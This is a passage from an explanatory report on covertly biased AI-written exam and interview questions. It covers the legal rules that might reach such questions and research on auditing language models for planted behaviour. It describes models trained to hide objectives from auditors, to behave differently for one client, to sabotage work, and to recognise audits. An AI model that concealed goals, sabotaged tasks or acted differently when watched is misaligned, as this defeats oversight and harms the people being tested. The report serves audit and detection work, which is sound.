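3. The applicant can still win by identifying an equally useful practice with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt.

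The first step concerns impact, not DIF, so a perfectly fair algebra test could fail it. The second step is roughly the question a psychometrician asks about the construct. DIF analysis is perhaps most useful at the third step, because an employer whose AI system can write fifty questions on the same skill will find it hard to argue that it had no alternative to a question with large DIF.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to avoid relying on disparate-impact liability as far as the law allows and to give its enforcement the lowest priority. The EEOC later told its staff to close charges that rested on disparate impact alone. It had also withdrawn its guidance on AI and discrimination, HR Dive reported. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII, and applicants can still sue employers themselves. The order mainly deprived them of an agency that could investigate on their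 behalf. This matters a great deal for covert bias because rejected applicants rarely see other applicants' scores.

### The four-fifths rule and New York City's audits

Federal guidelines from 1978 offer a rough test for disparate impact. An *impact ratio* is one group's pass rate divided by the highest pass rate of any group. If 120 of 200 reference-group applicants pass an interview (60%) and 45 of 100 focal-group applicants do (45%), the ratio is 45 ÷ 60, or 0.75. Under the *four-fifths rule*, agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The rule is a guide for enforcement, and courts also consider whether the difference in pass rates is statistically significant.

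The ratio depends heavily on what share of candidates pass. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 points would break the rule only if fewer than about 10.6% of white-named candidates got a yes. In an early field experiment that Gao and colleagues cite, human employers called back about 9.7% of applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, a ratio of 0.67.

The same arithmetic applies to a single biased question. Suppose two groups are equally able and their interview totals have a standard deviation of 15 points. One question lowers the focal group's average score by 2 points, and the rest of the interview is fair.

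| Reference group passing | Focal group passing | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44.7% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 16.5% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 7.9% | 0.79 |
| 5% | 3.8% | 0.75 |

The question is equally unfair in every row, but it breaks the rule only when the employer is very selective. Even then, the evidence would be weak, because chance often produces a gap of that size. With 200 applicants from each group and a 10% pass rate, about 20 reference-group members and 16 focal-group members would pass. If another question favoured the focal group by 2 points, the ratio would return to about 1 and neither fault would be detectable from it.

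New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, uses the same ratio. Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish the tool's impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, but anyone suing it under Title VII can use that ratio as evidence.

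For tools that produce scores, the city's rules compare the share of each group that scores above the median. In the example above, the ratio of those shares would be about 0.89 even if the employer interviewed only the top 5%, where the actual ratio is 0.75. The law covers only tools that produce something like a score, a classification or a recommendation, so it probably wouldn't cover a system that writes questions for a human interviewer to ask and mark.

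Enforcement has been weak. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller criticised enforcement in a December 2025 audit (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

### Mobley v. Workday

The main American test case concerns software that ranks job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software's maker, Workday, in 2023, claiming its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In 2024 the judge dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue, on the theory that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that used its software.

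In May 2025, less than a month after the presidential order, the judge provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. More than 15,000 have done so. In 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, because Workday is headquartered there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to reject wider classes for claims based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The plaintiffs challenge three features, which compare résumés with job postings, measure how well applications fit, and find past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies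 built these features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined the suit. The hearing on the age group is set for 9 March 2027, according to Mills.

Workday's objection to the evidence is reasonable, because if each employer configures the software differently, an impact ratio pooled over hundreds of employers could hide a serious bias at one of them or suggest a bias that none of them has. Yet applicants would struggle to prove which feature scored them when only Workday and its customers hold the records. Workday and the employer can also blame each other, which may leave neither responsible. Connecticut has tried to address part of this problem. Mills reports that under a law that took effect on 1 October 2026, employers there cannot use AI as a defence against a discrimination claim.

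Even a complete victory for Mobley would settle little about interview questions, because the disputed features rank applications and find candidates. But it would make suing the companies that supply AI interviewers easier.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the developer's process more than the results. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if employers use them to filter applications or evaluate candidates. In education, systems that decide on admission or evaluate what students have learned are also high-risk. The education list does not name tools that only draft exam questions, so their status is less clear than that of an AI interviewer that scores candidates.

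The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their training and test data for possible biases, document how the system works, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. It does not set an impact ratio. Its duties for these uses were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

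The logs may help most in finding a covertly biased question, because checks on how questions are assigned and answers are marked depend on them. American employers can keep the same records, but none of the American rules described here requires them to log every AI-written question.

### Which rules would reach a single biased question

| Rule | What it looks at | Would it reach one biased question? |
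|---|---|---|
| Disparate treatment | Intent | Yes, if someone can prove why the question is there |
| Disparate impact | Results of a particular practice | Yes, if the question alone can eliminate people; otherwise rarely |
| Four-fifths rule | Pass rates | Only if it moves the pass rate enough |
| Local Law 144 | Published ratios for a scoring tool | Only through its effect on the total score |
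| Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) | Disability-related questions, and criteria that screen out disabled people | Yes, for disability only |
| EU AI Act | The developer's checks and records | Indirectly |

Disparate impact depends on what counts as a practice. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black and 80% of white candidates for promotion passed a state agency's written test, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that only the final result mattered. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the test had eliminated people before the final stage. By the same reasoning, applicants should be able to challenge a question if a wrong answer leads to automatic rejection, even if the employer's overall hiring looks balanced. A question that adds a few points to a total is harder to challenge, because applicants would have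 to show that those points changed who got the job.

Under the ADA, employers may not ask disability-related questions or require medical examinations before making a conditional job offer. In October 2026 the ACLU (2026) asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Emotify, a Criteria Corporation test in which applicants match facial expressions to emotions. The ACLU argues that the tasks closely resemble clinical tests for autism. If the department agrees that they amount to a medical examination, using even one of them before an offer could break the law, regardless of pass rates.

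D.K.'s complaint relies on another part of the ADA, which covers tests that screen out or tend to screen out a person because of a disability. She does not need data on hundreds of other deaf applicants to make that case. But someone who suspects that a question is biased by race or sex would need every candidate's score on that question, and New York's published audits do not include those scores.

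## Searching the item-writing model for a planted bias

An auditor who cannot get candidates' scores may still be able to examine the model that wrote the questions. If someone trained it to disadvantage a group, traces of this may remain in the model, its training data or its output. Researchers have tested this by planting hidden behaviours in language models and asking other people or models to find them. No published experiment seems to have planted a habit of writing covertly biased test questions, so the evidence comes from models trained to do other things.

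### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran the best-known test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During training, programs called *reward models* score a language model's answers so that it learns to give higher-scoring ones. The researchers invented 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly. One was that they give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong there.

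The training had three stages, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*:

1. The researchers trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, on invented documents that described the 52 preferences as fact.
2. They trained it to act on most of these preferences, holding a few back to see whether it would also act on ones it had only read about.
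3. They trained it to hide this objective when questioned.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and samples of its training data, and all found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and failed despite extensive efforts, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*.

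The successful teams relied heavily on *sparse autoencoders*, tools that split a model's internal activity into separate features, many of which match recognisable concepts. These features led auditors to the invented documents. UNU's *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives* reports that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning sometimes worked as well. Another method was to have the model write the user's next message, because training had taught it to hide its objective only when it wrote as the assistant. This revealed the objective in only 1.2% of samples.

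The game involved only one model and four teams, too few to estimate a detection rate. The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which mattered more. The data may have made the job unusually easy, because the documents openly described the preferences. Someone training an item-writing model could instead use a few thousand slanted exam questions that each look ordinary, and a search for documents about disadvantaging girls would find nothing.

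Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B so that others could use it. After the concealment training, prompting tricks almost never got their version to confess. They found an internal feature that became active when the model acted on the false beliefs, but they had no teams of auditors to test whether it would help in an audit.

### Behaviour reserved for one client

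An item writer could also behave normally for everyone except one client. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, including some that praised work only when the user seemed to be a researcher at Anthropic. An AI auditor investigated each model and could make up to ten guesses about what was wrong with it. It succeeded about 37% of the time using conversation alone, and more than 50% of the time with the best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts.

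In ordinary conversation, the auditor often missed the model's special treatment of Anthropic staff, because the model behaves normally until someone mentions Anthropic. The auditor found it by having the model write likely user messages, some of which began by saying that the user worked there. The same method might reveal the name of a client whose tests an item-writing model had learned to slant.

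In another experiment, reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher correctly classified all five models within two hours.

The automated auditor's reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had rated each incriminating conversation correctly, but averaging hid those ratings. Someone auditing an item writer should therefore read the most suspicious items as well as the summary statistics. The test was fairly easy, since nobody had trained these models to conceal the sabotage.

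### Planted bias by race, sex and age

The closest experiment to testing a biased item writer used models that answer medical exam questions. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, planted one of three biases in each of 163 models, and an AI auditor tried to identify the bias. The auditor saw ten of the model's answers, including some to questions that triggered the bias, and could then write its own test cases. The table also shows how often a model's written reasoning openly relied on the patient's group when the model chose the biased answer.

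| Planted bias | Models | Reasoning relied on the group | How easily the auditor found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower doses for Asian patients | 61 | 79% | Most easily |
| Rheumatoid arthritis diagnosed in women | 59 | 44% | In between |
| Aggressive treatment for young patients | 43 | 9% | Least easily |

The auditor mostly found biases that the models had stated in writing. This is discouraging for an audit of test questions, because a question about a yacht can favour richer pupils without mentioning wealth. The auditor might have done better if it had used more of its turns. Without tools for looking inside the model, it used an average of only 3.4 out of 15. Those tools helped it find the race bias, but one of them made the age bias harder to find.

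These biases were also strong. The models chose the biased answer on at least 60% of the triggering questions, or at least 75% for the bias about women. Someone slanting a test could spread a much weaker preference over many items. Because all 163 models had a planted bias, the results don't show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one.

### Diff mining

Instead of guessing what to ask, an auditor can compare the model with the version that existed before its last round of training, known as fine-tuning. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, do this with *logits*, the scores a language model gives to every possible next word or word fragment before it picks one. (These are different from the logits of the Rasch model.) For a word v after a text x, the change is

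Δ(v, x) = score after fine-tuning − score before fine-tuning

The method has four steps:

1. Take about 1,000 ordinary texts, such as web pages, and run both versions of the model on the first 30 positions of each.
2. At every position, calculate Δ for every word in the vocabulary.
3. Keep the 100 words whose scores rose most at that position.
4. Count how often each word made the cut across all 30,000 positions, and list the most frequent ones.

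Suppose that after "They crossed the", fine-tuning raises the score of "river" from 6.0 to 6.1 and that of "yacht" from 1.0 to 2.5. The ratio of the two words' probabilities is e raised to the difference in their scores, so the model goes from being about 148 times as likely to write "river" as "yacht" to about 37 times as likely. Someone reading its output would rarely see the change, but "yacht" has a Δ of 1.5 and could easily be on the list.

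On the open copy of Marks's model, the list contained words related to at least a third of the 52 false beliefs, including "chocolate" and the names of several chemical elements. The results depended on the texts used. For example, a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual texts. For an item-writing model, exam questions in the relevant subjects would probably work better than web pages.

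The method requires the scores from both versions, and both must split text into the same word fragments. A company that rents a model through an online service may have neither the scores nor the earlier version. Comparing versions also cannot reveal a bias already in the earlier one, just as DIF analysis misses a bias that all the items share. If the bias comes from a hidden instruction in the prompt, the weights have not changed, so the auditor needs the prompt.

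Even a good list would only be a lead, because honest fine-tuning on exam questions also raises the scores of many words. "Yacht" may be on the list because the training set had a chapter on sailing. A bias in style could be harder to spot than one in content. A model trained to write long, winding sentences might mostly favour words such as "which" and "although", but Kocher and colleagues removed common words like these before judging whether a list was relevant.

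In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) use the same two models in a different way. They attach a very small trainable component to the earlier model and train the component to imitate the suspect model. It is too small to copy every change, so it tends to pick up the strongest consistent one and exaggerate it. An automated auditor detected a model's hidden preference for the soft drink Fanta in 33% of sessions before this treatment and 100% after it. For a preference for owls, the rate rose from 37% to 70%.

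With a model from another family, the rates after treatment were only 40% for owls and 47% for Fanta. Talaei and colleagues expect demographic stereotypes to be harder, because they may consist of many small changes instead of one strong preference. They leave stereotypes to future work.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not be enough to clear an item writer. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported *subliminal learning*, in which one language model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

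1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers.
2. Throw out any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a "student", a copy of the same model without the instruction about cats, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal. It now says "cat" more often than before.

A developer could create a similar problem by accident. If a biased copy of a model writes the training examples for another copy, the second copy might acquire the bias even if every example looks unbiased. An auditor should therefore read the training data and also find out which model produced it.

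The effect seems fragile, however. Nief and colleagues found that it depended on the size of the small add-on they trained in place of the full model, and that it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instructions. When these matched the ones used in training, one student named wolves in 50% of its answers, up from 9%. Without any opening instructions, the figure never rose above about 13%. But Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through the company's own service, whose methods are not public, so a developer who uses such a service cannot rule it out.

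In all these experiments, the signal acted on student models, which changed because training adjusted their weights to match the teacher model's choice of numbers. Nothing suggests that reading 378 instead of 232 in a mathematics question would affect a pupil, or that the numbers could make the question harder for one group. Subliminal learning could carry a bias into the item-writing model, but the bias would reach test-takers only if it affected the content, wording or scoring of the items.

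### Comparing items written for different groups

An auditor without access to weights or training data can still study what the model writes. The auditor asks for many items, using prompts that differ only in the stated candidates or client, and looks for differences between the items that the test plan doesn't explain. This check is a proposal, since nobody seems to have tested it on exam questions.

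1. Write one request that fixes the subject, topics, difficulty and format, with a blank for the candidates or the client.
2. Fill the blank with the groups or clients of interest. Also make versions that differ in something irrelevant, such as the colour of the school's logo, to see how much the output varies anyway.
3. Send each version many times in random order, always in a new session with no history.
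4. Have people or a program label every item's topic, setting, vocabulary and sentence length without seeing which version of the request produced it.
5. Look for differences in half of the items, then test those differences on the other half, to weed out the false alarms that thousands of comparisons produce.
6. Mix the items and assign them at random to real test-takers from each group, to find out whether one set is harder and for whom.

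The first five steps need no test-takers and are cheap. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of items on some topic under two versions of the request, detecting the difference four times out of five takes about

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

items per version. For a topic such as electrical conductivity, with shares of 5% and 10%, this is about 430. Items from the same session tend to resemble one another, so the auditor would need more of them if each session produced several. With ten per session and a correlation of .1 between them, the number rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, to about 820.

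Researchers have made similar comparisons with other material. In *LLMs are Biased Teachers* (2024), language models chose or wrote explanations of school subjects for students who differed only in one stated characteristic, such as race, disability or income. *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews* (2024) counted the topics of questions from human interviewers and found that the interviewers were almost three times as likely to ask women as men about gender empowerment.

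A poorly designed audit could miss a real bias or report a false one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicants' names. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant bias after correction, although the method recovered disparities that they had planted. The models almost always recognised an obvious audit, and the order of the candidates had as large an effect as any demographic difference. An auditor of an item-writing model should therefore request each group's questions separately and indicate the group indirectly, for example by naming a school district.

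Like comparing randomised versions of a single item, this check misses any slant that all the versions share. To catch one, the auditor should give the same test plan to people or to an unrelated model and include their items in the comparison.

### The missing experiment

The audits of planted behaviours are reasonable evidence that access matters and that auditors can sometimes find a hidden objective without knowing what it is. They cannot show how often an auditor would catch a biased item writer, because most of the planted behaviours become obvious once someone sees the right example, such as chocolate in a recipe where it doesn't belong. Even a close reading of a single question about electrical conductivity can't establish that the item writer is biased.

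One study measured a bias in model-written tests, but the test-takers were also models. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write translation tests in languages such as Bemba, a language spoken in Zambia. All three models took every test, and the model that had written a test also marked it. Averaged over four languages, each model outscored the other two on its own tests.

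Part of the advantage came from the marking. When an independent program marked the translations instead, each model still ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own tests than on the others'. Xu and colleagues trace this to habits of phrasing, which persisted even though the prompt asked for variety. Nobody had planted the bias, so this is a case of emergent bias in AI-written tests. The finding does not show that a model's phrasing would favour one group of people over another.

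A direct experiment would be fairly simple to set up. Researchers could train several item-writing models to favour one group in ways that reviewers would accept, and train several others on ordinary questions. Auditors with different levels of access would then try to identify the biased models. The ordinary models are essential because without them, an auditor could catch every biased one by calling all the models biased. The researchers would also have to give the items to people from both groups, in a trial with nothing at stake, to check that the planted bias affects scores, since a model whose questions only look biased would be a poor test of the auditors.
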